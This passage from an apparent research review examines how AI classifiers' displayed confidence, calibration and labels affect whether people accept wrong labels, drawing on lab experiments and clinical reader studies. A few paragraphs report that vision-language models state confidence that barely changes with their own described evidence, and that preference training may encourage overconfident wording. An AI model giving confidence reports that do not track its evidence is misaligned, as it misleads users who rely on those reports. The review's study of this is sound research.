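Two further experiments on miscalibration didn't use photographs. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice included a phrase indicating whether the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

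People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It rose by only 2 points where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. People who started with the right answer gave it up about one time in three when wrong advice came with high confidence, and about one time in seven when it came with low confidence. Low confidence also led people to ignore a lot of good advice.

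The experiment used different puzzles for each combination, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. People gave up right answers even less often with moderate confidence than with low confidence, which hints at such an effect. If only the phrases had mattered, the rate for the moderate phrase should have fallen between the other two.

Fregosi and colleagues also use "calibrated" in an unusual way, to describe single answers. They call an answer calibrated if it is right and confident or wrong and unconfident. The experiment compares these answers with ones that are right and unconfident or wrong and confident. In the usual sense of the word, even a calibrated model is sometimes wrong with high confidence.

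In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to an ordinary improvement in calibration. In one task, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibrating the model cut the average gap between its probabilities and the real frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. People trusted the calibrated model about as much as the original, and their decisions followed its predictions about as closely.

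The team got a larger effect by changing the calibrated probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With the team's value of 0.71 for γ, people perceive a stated 90% as about 79%, so the display exaggerated high probabilities to make the perceived values match the calibrated ones. This made people's decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone did, but their trust ratings again stayed about the same.

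The result doesn't apply directly to photographs. People in the rain task had no evidence except the forecast, while someone looking at a blurred photo of an animal can weigh the percentage against what they see. If the classifier had mislabeled the image, people who followed its prediction more closely would also accept the wrong label more often.

### When miscalibration helps

Inflated confidence can improve decisions if people would otherwise ignore too much good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to AI advice, then altered the AI's displayed confidence to produce the best final decisions. In four tasks involving images, text and tables, showing the AI as more confident than it was made people more accurate and more confident in their final answers.

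This is consistent with the results from the city photographs. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 images that each belong to one of two classes, and the AI is right on 60 of them. If the person switches to the AI's label 40% of the time whether or not it is right, inflating the AI's confidence might raise that to 60%. The person would adopt 12 more right labels and 8 more wrong ones, so their accuracy would rise even though they accepted more errors. If the AI were right on only 40 of the images, the same change would make the person less accurate.

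Deflated confidence may have a different benefit. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the classifier's labels.

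Participants later judged new cells without the AI. Only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated, mainly because they gave fewer extreme estimates. Classification accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. Participants saw the classifier's output only after making each practice judgement, so the experiment didn't measure whether they accepted its wrong labels. It suggests that people who regularly see moderate probabilities may become less certain of their own judgement. They might then be quicker to doubt their judgement of an ambiguous image, but also more willing to accept a label to which the classifier assigns a high probability.

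### What a calibrated 55% would do

The experiment with city photographs gives the clearest evidence that high displayed confidence makes people adopt wrong labels, because the advice was equally accurate in every group. This matters for ambiguous images because some classifiers are highly confident about them, as seen in the AmbiGAN tests. But a well-calibrated classifier would often show something like "cat, 55%" for such an image, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of showing a figure like that.

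In the Singapore experiments, the well-calibrated AI could show scores as low as 55%. The team called it well calibrated because its average confidence matched its overall accuracy, so labels shown at 55% weren't necessarily right 55% of the time. The yellow border doesn't show how often those labels were right either, because it marks every score below 80%.

Everyone in the city experiments also saw a confidence figure, so the experiments show that inflated confidence is worse than accurate confidence, but not whether showing an accurate figure is better than showing none.

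Nor is it obvious how people would interpret the figure. Li and Steyvers estimated what their participants believed before they received any feedback. For a displayed confidence *c*, the typical participant expected the AI to be right with probability *v*, where

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = 0.60 + 0.69 × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

People initially took a stated 50% to mean about 65%, and would have taken 55% to mean about 68%. But the prospect theory formula used by Nizri and colleagues implies that a stated 55% feels like about 49%. In the odds model, someone who leans slightly against "cat", with *u* = 0.4, accepts the label if they read 55% as 68% but rejects it if they read it as 49%. Both formulas come from tasks in which people didn't judge real photographs, so neither shows which reading is more common for ambiguous images.

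Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing probabilities can make people more doubtful. The 2022 follow-up by the group in Rio de Janeiro showed people class probabilities for photographs of animals. According to a summary by Nizri and colleagues, the probabilities did not significantly improve the calibration of people's trust, especially when the animals were hard to tell apart, and sometimes increased scepticism. This counts against a general tendency for probabilities to make labels more convincing, but the summary gives no figures and doesn't separate right labels from wrong ones.

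### Confidence that a model states in words

A growing number of people identify images with vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. When asked how sure it is, a model generates more text, which may not match any probability it calculated. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), for example, researchers gave the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In 4% to 11% of cases the output contained no number, often because the model responded with a phrase such as "somewhat confident".

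*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) notes that many commercial models can be used only through text, so their stated confidence is the main way to learn how uncertain they are. To make stated confidence more accurate, the paper proposes a prompt that first asks the model how confident it is about what the image shows, then asks for its overall confidence.

Even when a model rates its confidence in what it sees and in its reasoning separately, the scores may not depend on the description that comes with them. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested a model that described what it saw, reasoned about it, and rated its confidence in each step from 0 to 10. When researchers varied parts of the description and reasoning, the model's confidence in what it saw barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to between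 70% and 79%. Suppose such a model describes a pointed ear, labels the dog at dusk "cat" and rates its confidence at 9 out of 10. The rating might have been much the same with a different description, though a reader would naturally assume that it reflects how clearly the ear is visible.

These papers test the models and don't measure how people respond to the figures. Research on text gives some reason for concern. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that English-language models are less accurate when they express certainty, and that training on people's preferences can encourage confident wording because people prefer it. It also cites work in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. If that holds for images, "I'm fairly sure it's a cat" could be more persuasive than a bare "cat" or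 a claim of certainty.

To test this, a study would need to show people the same ambiguous image and the same wrong label, with the model's confidence given as a percentage, as a phrase or not at all, and measure how often they accept the label. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which reports a workshop with users, treats trust as a choice between handing a task to the model and doing it oneself. People who see a photograph and a label together do something in between, because they can check the label themselves before accepting it.

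## How ambiguity and the user's own doubt change reliance

People can accept a wrong label for an ambiguous image even when they see no probability. If someone can't decide whether an image shows a cat or a dog, the label "cat" may be enough to make them choose cat. Researchers have measured this influence by withholding labels or deliberately showing wrong ones.

### Wrong labels for ambiguous phrases

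Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) used text instead of images in *Know What Not To Know*. Participants read phrases that other people had written to describe either a laptop or a jacket, and decided which product each phrase was about, while simulated software suggested answers.

The team first asked 30 people to label a larger set of phrases. It then chose 20 clear phrases that all 30 had labeled correctly and the ten ambiguous ones that had drawn the most "don't know" answers. In one ambiguous phrase, the writer said only that quality mattered more than brand, and 63% of the 30 people couldn't tell which product it described. Every phrase had a correct label because the team knew what its writer had been describing.

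All participants saw correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous phrases, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw none and a third saw wrong ones. The results cover 108 people who passed the attention checks.

| Suggestions for ambiguous phrases | Correct answers | Reported no influence | Rated competence (1 to 7) | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 47% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
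| None | 69% | – | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 56% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Correct ones raised it by only 7 points, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. This is partly because most people were right without help, so there were more right answers to change than wrong ones to fix. Even so, wrong suggestions reduced the number of correct answers by about 39% (27 ÷ 69), while correct suggestions reduced the number of wrong answers by only about 23% (7 ÷ 31). Papenmeier and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future work.

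If these figures held regardless of the software's accuracy, its suggestions for ambiguous phrases would help only if more than 79% of them were right (27 ÷ 34). The classifiers that Weiss and colleagues tested on ambiguous digits picked the more probable class only 53% of the time. But people would probably follow a less reliable system less often. The simulated software was always right about the clear phrases, which gave participants good reason to trust it on the ambiguous ones.

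Of the people who saw wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions hadn't influenced them, but at least some of them were probably mistaken. If that 56% had averaged 69%, the same as people who saw no suggestions, the other 44% must have averaged about 8% for the overall average to be 42%. The standard deviation of the scores would then have been at least 30 points, but it was 21.

Withholding suggestions didn't significantly lower the software's ratings for competence, trustworthiness or overall performance. With about 36 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a point. The software withheld only a third of its suggestions, and the researchers had told this group in advance that the software couldn't always reach a decision. People may give lower ratings to a photo app that often gives no answer and doesn't explain why.

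Since the software never gave a wrong suggestion for a clear phrase, the experiment can't show whether ambiguity made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Wrong labels for easy images

People also follow wrong labels for images they can classify easily. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a mostly dark sample was positive, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Some participants saw "positive" or "negative" above each picture, supposedly from an AI, but without a probability.

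In the first experiment, the AI labeled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and mislabeled the other ten, which were 40% dark and 60% light. These 40/60 samples weren't ambiguous, since people without the AI misclassified only about 7%. People who saw the AI's labels misclassified 22%. In two further experiments, people misclassified 35% and 37% of these samples with the AI, and 6% and 7% without it.

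The wrong labels therefore raised errors by 15 to 30 points, compared with 27 points for Papenmeier and colleagues' ambiguous phrases. The tasks are too different to compare precisely, but wrong labels can evidently have a large effect on clear images too. Vicente and Matute suggest that the coloured labels drew attention away from the samples, which took more effort to judge. Looking more carefully would have corrected those mistakes, but it wouldn't help when a photograph is too dark to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

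The second and third experiments also included ambiguous samples, with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Participants always judged these 50/50 samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified 40/60 samples without the AI, and how often they gave 50/50 samples the label that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples.

| Judged without the AI | Experiment 2: after using it | Experiment 2: never used it | Experiment 3: after using it | Experiment 3: before using it |
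|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 samples | 18% | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| 50/50 samples | 58% | 43% | 74% | 53% |

The AI's influence continued after its labels disappeared, and it extended to ambiguous images that the AI had never labeled. But ambiguity didn't clearly strengthen this influence. In the second experiment, earlier use of the AI added 13 points for the clear samples and 15 for the ambiguous ones. In the third, it added 26 points for the clear samples and 21 for the ambiguous ones.

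People may have learned the wrong rule. If the AI calls both 60/40 and 40/60 samples positive, it makes sense to call a 50/50 sample positive too. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people needed time to resume careful judgement after relying on the AI. That could explain why they kept making errors on 40/60 samples, but it wouldn't by itself explain why their answers on 50/50 samples leaned in one direction.

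### Difficult images and people who feel no doubt

An image can be difficult for people but easy for a classifier, or the reverse. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) varied these two kinds of difficulty separately, using handwritten digits from MNIST. Some of the difficult digits had missing strokes, and others resembled two digits, such as a 4 and a 9. The team sorted the digits by how accurately people had identified them in a preliminary study. They measured the classifier's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its predictions varied.

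Each of 659 participants classified one digit after seeing the AI's label, sometimes with an explanation but never with a probability. Their odds of being right were about 11 times as high for digits that people found easy as for difficult ones. But their rate of agreement with the AI's label did not differ significantly between easy and difficult digits.

Difficulty may still have affected wrong-label acceptance, because the team combined right and wrong labels when testing its effect. In Ingram and colleagues' experiment, for example, cropping and blurring the photographs barely changed average acceptance but more than quadrupled wrong-label acceptance. Something similar may have happened with the digits. If agreement stayed the same while accuracy fell, people must have either accepted more wrong labels or replaced more of them with other wrong digits.

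In a parallel study, 665 people judged whether online reviews were good, average or bad. They agreed with the AI more often when the review was easy for people to classify, the opposite of what the team expected.

People often don't notice when an image is ambiguous. Only 34.5% of those who saw a difficult digit said they weren't very confident in their answer, and only 14% of those who saw a difficult review did. An app therefore can't rely on its users to recognise when they need help.

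Even with an explanation, participants also recognised the AI's uncertainty for only 22% of the digits on which it was uncertain. In the odds model, showing them an accurate low probability should therefore make them accept fewer labels.

Some explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's label, including when it was wrong. The effect was clearest for the explanation that showed similar digits from the classifier's training data. However, each combination of explanation, difficulty, AI uncertainty and correctness used a single digit, so the choice of digits could partly explain the effect.

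### Tolerance for risk and ambiguity

People may also differ in how much uncertainty they can tolerate. Schmidt and Biessmann, in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this with lotteries before asking 248 online workers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In each lottery, the worker chose between a certain $0.25 and a chance to win up to $6.25. Sometimes the odds of winning were visible, and sometimes they were partly hidden. The researchers modeled the value of a lottery to each worker as

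value = (*p* − *βA*/2) × *v*^*α*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *A* is the proportion of the odds that is hidden and *v* is the prize. A worker with *α* below 1 is averse to risk, and one with *β* above 0 is averse to ambiguity. If half the odds are hidden and the true chance of winning is 50%, a worker with a *β* of 0.4 treats it as 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 40%.

The workers then judged 50 reviews. One group saw only the reviews, a second also saw a model's label and three highlighted words, and a third saw all of this plus the model's confidence. The model labeled 80% of the reviews correctly. Both displays with labels significantly increased workers' agreement with the model but not their accuracy, mainly because workers agreed with more of its wrong labels.

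Risk-averse workers were more influenced by the model than risk-tolerant ones. Ambiguity tolerance made no significant difference. The researchers caution that some combinations of traits were too rare to test well. For example, only 21 workers were both risk-tolerant and ambiguity-averse.

"Ambiguity" in this experiment means hidden odds, not a review or an image that fits two classes. People who see only a label face this kind of ambiguity because they don't know how likely the label is to be right. Adding the model's confidence reveals the odds, at least if it is well calibrated. The results don't establish that people who dislike hidden odds respond most to a confidence figure, though one might expect them to.

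### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

A label shown with an image can act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough away from. Asking people to judge the image first might prevent this. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this idea by asking 86 people whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

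Participants judged some pairs with the AI's answer on screen from the start. For others, they answered first, then saw the AI's answer and answered again only if it differed from theirs. Judging first seemed to help, since the share of decisions in which participants saw wrong advice and accepted it fell from 2.1% to 0.9%. But this measure leaves out cases where a participant's first answer had the same mistake as the AI's, because those participants never saw the advice and couldn't change their answer.

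The following table includes them. It covers only the pairs that the AI got wrong.

| | AI's answer shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same mistake before seeing any advice | Not recorded | 26% |
| Accepted the wrong answer after seeing it | 28% | 12% |
| Ended with the AI's wrong answer | 28% | 38% |

Participants were thus more likely to end up with the AI's wrong answer when they judged first. They did better on the pairs the AI got right, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Judging first can help people resist a wrong label if they start with the right answer. On an ambiguous image, many people may start with the same wrong answer as the classifier, and a system that gives advice only when its label differs from theirs won't correct that mistake.

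In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, some people judged 40 tissue samples alone before the AI's labels appeared. Their errors on 40/60 samples rose from 7% to 37% once they saw the labels, the same rate as people who had used the AI from the start.

In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could ask for an AI's advice, and they did so on 27% of face pairs. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. The researchers conclude that people asked when they were unsure, which made them more willing to accept the answer. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice always appeared.

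This suggests that doubt increases reliance, but doesn't prove it. Participants chose when to ask for advice, so the pairs they asked about may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiments also didn't identify which pairs were ambiguous.

### Similarity scores beside the label

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 75 people the AI's answer of "match" or "mismatch", sometimes with a score for how similar the two faces were. Adding the score raised the odds of a correct decision by 36% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the odds fell by about 27%, although this wasn't statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and participants relied on the AI more.

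The AI labeled a pair a match if its similarity score was above 60%. A similarity score isn't a class probability, so 62% meant that the pair was just above the threshold, not that the label had a 62% chance of being right. Most of the AI's wrong answers had scores close to 60%, so the scores could have helped people spot likely errors. But people didn't make significantly fewer errors when they saw the scores, and they gave more answers as "definite".

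People respond differently if they have to ask for the score. In the group's later paper, 77 participants always saw the AI's answer and could also request the score. They requested it for 20% of the pairs that the AI got wrong but only 12% of those it got right. They also agreed with the AI less often after asking. Kokje and colleagues think people requested scores when they doubted the AI, whereas they had asked for its answer when they doubted themselves.

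### Telling people to be sceptical

Designers often warn people that an AI can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning in four experiments with 131 people in total. Participants classified either coloured shapes, using rules they had learned from examples, or photographs that might be real or AI-generated. They classified 216 images alone, then did the task with simulated AI advice in a later session. The accuracy of the advice was usually about 90%, but midway through the session it fell in three steps to 45%.

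Before using the AI, one group read that it was generally very good but could make errors. The other group read the same information, plus advice to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with *d′*, a score for how well someone tells two classes apart, where 0 is no better than guessing. AI advice raised *d′* by an average of 0.85 in the group told to be sceptical and 0.89 in the other group. The researchers conclude that the instruction worsened performance, but the difference is small and the estimates overlap. In one of the four experiments, the instruction improved performance.

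| Change in *d′* compared with working alone | Told to be sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

Participants told to be sceptical gained less from right advice. They may have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The instruction had no clear effect on how often people accepted the AI's answers.

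General scepticism doesn't help people tell which labels are wrong. In the odds model, it lowers the accuracy they assume for every label, so they should reject more right labels as well as more wrong ones. To tell them apart, people need evidence against a particular label, which an ambiguous image may not contain. A warning that appears only once is also easy to forget. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed visible did reduce overreliance on a language model.

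### Conditions that researchers varied or only measured

Researchers can test whether a condition changes reliance if they vary it themselves, but if they only measure it, something else may explain its link to reliance. The following table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| Condition | How it varied | What else could explain a link with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Label withheld, right or wrong (phrases) | Randomly assigned | Chance differences between groups |
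| AI available or not (tissue samples) | Randomly assigned | Chance differences between groups |
| Instruction to be sceptical | Randomly assigned | Chance differences between groups |
| Advice before or after judgement | Each person tried both, with pairs rotated between them | A second look at the faces |
| Difficulty of digits | Researchers selected the digits | Other differences between the digits |
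| Asking for advice | Participants chose | The pairs on which they asked |
| Tolerance for risk or ambiguity | Measured with lotteries | Other differences between people |
| Rated accuracy of the AI | Measured after the task | Accepting a wrong label may make the AI seem accurate |

In the first two experiments by Vicente and Matute, people who followed more of the AI's wrong labels also rated it as more accurate. This correlation is hard to interpret. Trust in the AI may have led people to follow its labels, but anyone who accepted a wrong label without noticing the error would also count it as evidence that the AI was accurate. The correlation disappeared in the third experiment.

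None of these studies randomly varied how ambiguous the same image was while also comparing wrong labels with no label. It therefore remains possible that people accept more wrong labels on ambiguous images mainly because they would make the same mistakes more often on those images even without a label.

That possibility also affects the face-matching results. Kokje and colleagues found that people did much worse when the AI was wrong and attributed this to overreliance. But their later experiment showed that the pairs that misled the AI were also harder for people. Before seeing any advice, participants were wrong on 26% of those pairs and 11% of the others. When the AI's wrong answer was on screen from the start, they were wrong on 28%, only 2 or 3 points more. There were so few such pairs that the true effect could be several points larger, or there could be none.

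### Subtracting the effect of the label

Since a label can change people's answers without a probability, a study has to separate three quantities:

acceptance with a probability = unaided agreement + effect of the label + effect of the probability

*Unaided agreement* is the share of people who would choose the model's label without seeing it. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, this was 31% for the wrong labels, assuming that "laptop" and "jacket" were the only possible answers. Agreement rose to 58% when people saw the labels, an effect of 27 percentage points.

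Suppose another group had seen the same wrong labels with a displayed probability of 55%, and 54% of the group had accepted them. Showing the probability would have reduced acceptance by 4 points compared with showing the label alone. But a researcher who compared this group only with people who saw no label would find an increase of 23 points and might wrongly conclude that probabilities make errors more convincing.

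The film review experiment by Schmidt and Biessmann shows how this could happen. Workers who saw the model's confidence agreed with the model significantly more often than workers who saw only the review. But agreement was highest among workers who saw the label and highlighted words without the confidence, especially if they were risk-averse. The researchers reported no test of the difference between these two displays, so the confidence figure may have had no effect. The workers who saw only the review had no labels to follow, so comparing them with the confidence group doesn't show that confidence made the labels more persuasive.

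The 2022 experiment with noisy photographs had the same limitation, because it compared a full display of probabilities with no help. The bird experiment did include a label-only group. Showing the label and predicted features together raised agreement with the model's errors by 19 points, and the label accounts for an estimated 14 of those points.

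## Clinicians and users of recognition apps

People who read images professionally or choose to use a recognition app might resist wrong labels better than paid volunteers, because they usually know more about the subject and care more about the answer. Researchers often test clinicians in a *reader study*, where doctors diagnose stored images with and without an AI. If the researchers randomly choose which images each doctor reads with the AI, the study can show that the AI changed the diagnoses. But many reader studies compare no AI with a full display of class probabilities, so they can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the probabilities.

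### Four kinds of support for diagnosing skin lesions

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested four ways of helping people diagnose pigmented skin lesions. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and 169 of them were board-certified dermatologists. Participants assigned each image to one of seven diagnoses, such as melanoma or a harmless mole, first alone and then with one of the four kinds of help.

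| Support | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI class probabilities | A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Malignancy probability | One probability that the lesion was malignant | Did not improve |
| Similar images | Images with known diagnoses that the AI matched to the lesion | Did not improve |
| Crowd ratings | How often earlier participants had chosen each diagnosis | Rose |

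Participants also answered twice with the two displays that didn't help, so a second look probably doesn't explain the gain from class probabilities. However, nobody saw the AI's top diagnosis without the probabilities. Each batch contained equal numbers of the seven diagnoses, and the AI's average accuracy across the seven was 77.7%, so participants who always chose its top diagnosis would have been about as accurate as those who used the probabilities.

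The same is true of a later reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), which tested a newer model, PanDerm. Forty-one clinicians were right 69% of the time on their own and 80% of the time when they saw PanDerm's class probabilities. The model alone was right 81% of the time. The least competent clinicians gained the most, 17 percentage points, but they could have gained as much by copying the model's top label.

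Tschandl and colleagues found signs that people paid attention to the size of the probabilities. A participant's first diagnosis differed from the AI's top one in 1,313 cases, and participants switched to the AI's diagnosis in 685 (52%). They switched more often when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When they kept their own diagnosis, the AI had usually ranked it second or third.

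The odds model predicts this behaviour, but the team didn't vary the probabilities for the same lesion. The AI may assign a high probability to a lesion with clear signs of melanoma, and those same signs may persuade a doctor who looks again. Some participants might therefore have changed their minds even if they had seen only "melanoma" without a number.

Participants also relied on the AI more when they were in doubt, changing 37.5% of the diagnoses they were unsure about and 14.7% of those they were confident about. The team inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Experienced dermatologists gained nothing from the AI when they were confident, because they were usually right already.

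### High probabilities for wrong diagnoses

Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of faulty AI by swapping some of the probabilities so that the highest one belonged to a random wrong diagnosis. If the AI had given melanoma 85%, for example, a participant might have seen 85% for a harmless mole instead. The 155 participants in this experiment gained a median of 9.5 percentage points in accuracy when the probabilities were genuine and lost a median of 6.3 points when they were swapped. People at every level of experience lost accuracy with the swapped probabilities.

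Wrong AI output can evidently make even experts give up right answers. But everyone who saw the wrong diagnosis also saw its percentage, so the experiment can't show how much the percentage contributed to this effect.

The loss might be larger for ambiguous images. When a classifier mislabels an ambiguous lesion, it will usually give a condition that looks similar, whereas a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis is often a condition that looks nothing like the lesion. The team also excluded lesions with ambiguous laboratory reports, which made the reference labels more reliable but removed some of the cases in which a doctor would have the most trouble spotting an error.

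A smaller test came closer to ordinary practice. Eleven doctors diagnosed lesions from images, without knowing that they had already examined the same lesions in person. Doctors had found all the lesions suspicious enough to remove. The participants' original diagnoses were right 55.6% of the time, and their new ones, made with the AI's class probabilities, 75.0% of the time. They switched from removal to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions, without a matching increase in the number of malignant lesions they chose to leave in place. So probabilities from a good classifier can help with difficult cases, although this test also had no label-only display.

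### Chest X-rays on which the AI was unsure

A calibrated classifier often gives middling probabilities for ambiguous images. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023, report how such probabilities affect experts. They had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays for problems such as airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The researchers randomly chose which X-rays came with an AI's probability for each problem. The reference label for a problem was "present" if the average probability given by five chest specialists was above 0.5.

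The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a very low probability of a problem, but fell when the probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the AI's probabilities also improved accuracy among radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, and reduced it among those who would have been confident that there was no problem.

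It may seem odd that a probability close to even could do harm, since it doesn't strongly favour either answer. But a middling probability can be strong evidence if the problem is rare. Suppose that 10% of patients have an opacity and that a radiologist, after studying the X-ray, puts the probability at 5% for this patient. The AI gives 40%. If the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent, they should multiply their own odds by the AI's odds and divide by the odds for an average patient:

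final odds = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.32

The radiologist's estimate rises from 5% to 24%, which may be enough for them to order another test. That would be sensible if the AI had detected something they had missed. But if it had only picked up a faint shadow they had already dismissed, their estimate should have stayed near 5%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists double counted shared evidence in this way and also gave the AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the same data, also describes radiologists as underweighting the AI. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, though, because in Agarwal and colleagues' theory people who only underweight an AI still benefit from it.

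In the invented example, the AI gives the opacity only a 40% probability, so a label-only display would say "absent". If there is no opacity, that label is right, and the harm comes from the 40% making the radiologist doubt it rather than from the radiologist accepting a wrong label. Showing an uncertain probability can therefore cause errors by weakening people's belief in right labels. We can't tell from the experiment how often this happened, because radiologists saw either the probabilities or no AI output.

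Random assignment shows that the AI's output made radiologists less accurate on X-rays with middling probabilities, but not that the middling numbers themselves caused the drop. Those X-rays may differ from the rest in other ways, and only an experiment that showed different numbers for the same X-ray could isolate their effect.

Disputed reference labels don't seem to explain the pattern. It remained when the researchers kept only cases where the five specialists' average was clearly above or below 0.5.

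Clinicians can also resolve ambiguity with information from outside the image, which most participants in laboratory studies lack. An opacity could be fluid, pus or blood, but a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. Giving the radiologists each patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, while the AI's probabilities brought no significant improvement.

### Right advice ignored and wrong advice followed

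Doctors may lose more by ignoring an AI than by trusting it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong about 5 of the lesions. Its advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point.

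Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. The endoscopists watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heatmap but gave no probabilities.

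Roser and colleagues report that 16.4% of changed decisions (20 of 122) went from right to wrong after wrong AI guidance. Those 20 errors are only 2% of all 1,034 decisions. Measuring how well the endoscopists resisted the AI's errors requires counting the cases in which a doctor who was right without the AI received wrong guidance. There were 70 such cases, and doctors gave up their right answer in 20 of them (29%). The table shows the same calculation for both studies.

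| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | 82 of 569 (14%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 86 of 240 (36%) |
| Wrong without the AI, on cases the AI got wrong | 546 of 1,115 (49%) | 84 of 154 (55%) |
| Wrong with the AI, on cases the AI got wrong | 625 of 1,115 (56%) | 99 of 154 (64%) |

Küper and colleagues emphasise that dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 85.6% of cases (487 of 569). This figure excludes the 546 cases in which the dermatologist had already made an error before seeing the wrong advice. With those cases included, 56% of final answers were wrong when the AI was wrong, but the advice accounted for only 7 of those percentage points.

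Ignoring right advice led to many more wrong answers than following wrong advice. The dermatologists stuck to a wrong answer 1,245 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer only 82 times when it was wrong. The difference is mainly because the AI was usually right. The dermatologists were slightly more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong (14%) than to correct a wrong answer when it was right (10%).

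Part of that difference may come from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, whether the lesion was benign or malignant. A dermatologist who lowered the rating of a malignant lesion from 65 to 58 after seeing the AI's advice was scored as changing from right to wrong, even without calling the lesion benign. The 82 cases are therefore an upper limit on how often dermatologists switched to a wrong label.

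The percentages in this study couldn't have helped anyone find the AI's errors. The researchers set every rating 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so the AI's displayed confidence in its label was always 75% to 85%. This matched its overall accuracy of 79%, but the displayed confidence was just as high when the label was wrong. Every dermatologist saw these ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings made the wrong advice more or less convincing.

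The figure was 14% for dermatologists, who saw probabilities, and 29% for endoscopists, who did not. This comparison does not show that the probabilities caused the difference, because the two groups also judged different diseases with different AIs, and one worked from still images and the other from video.

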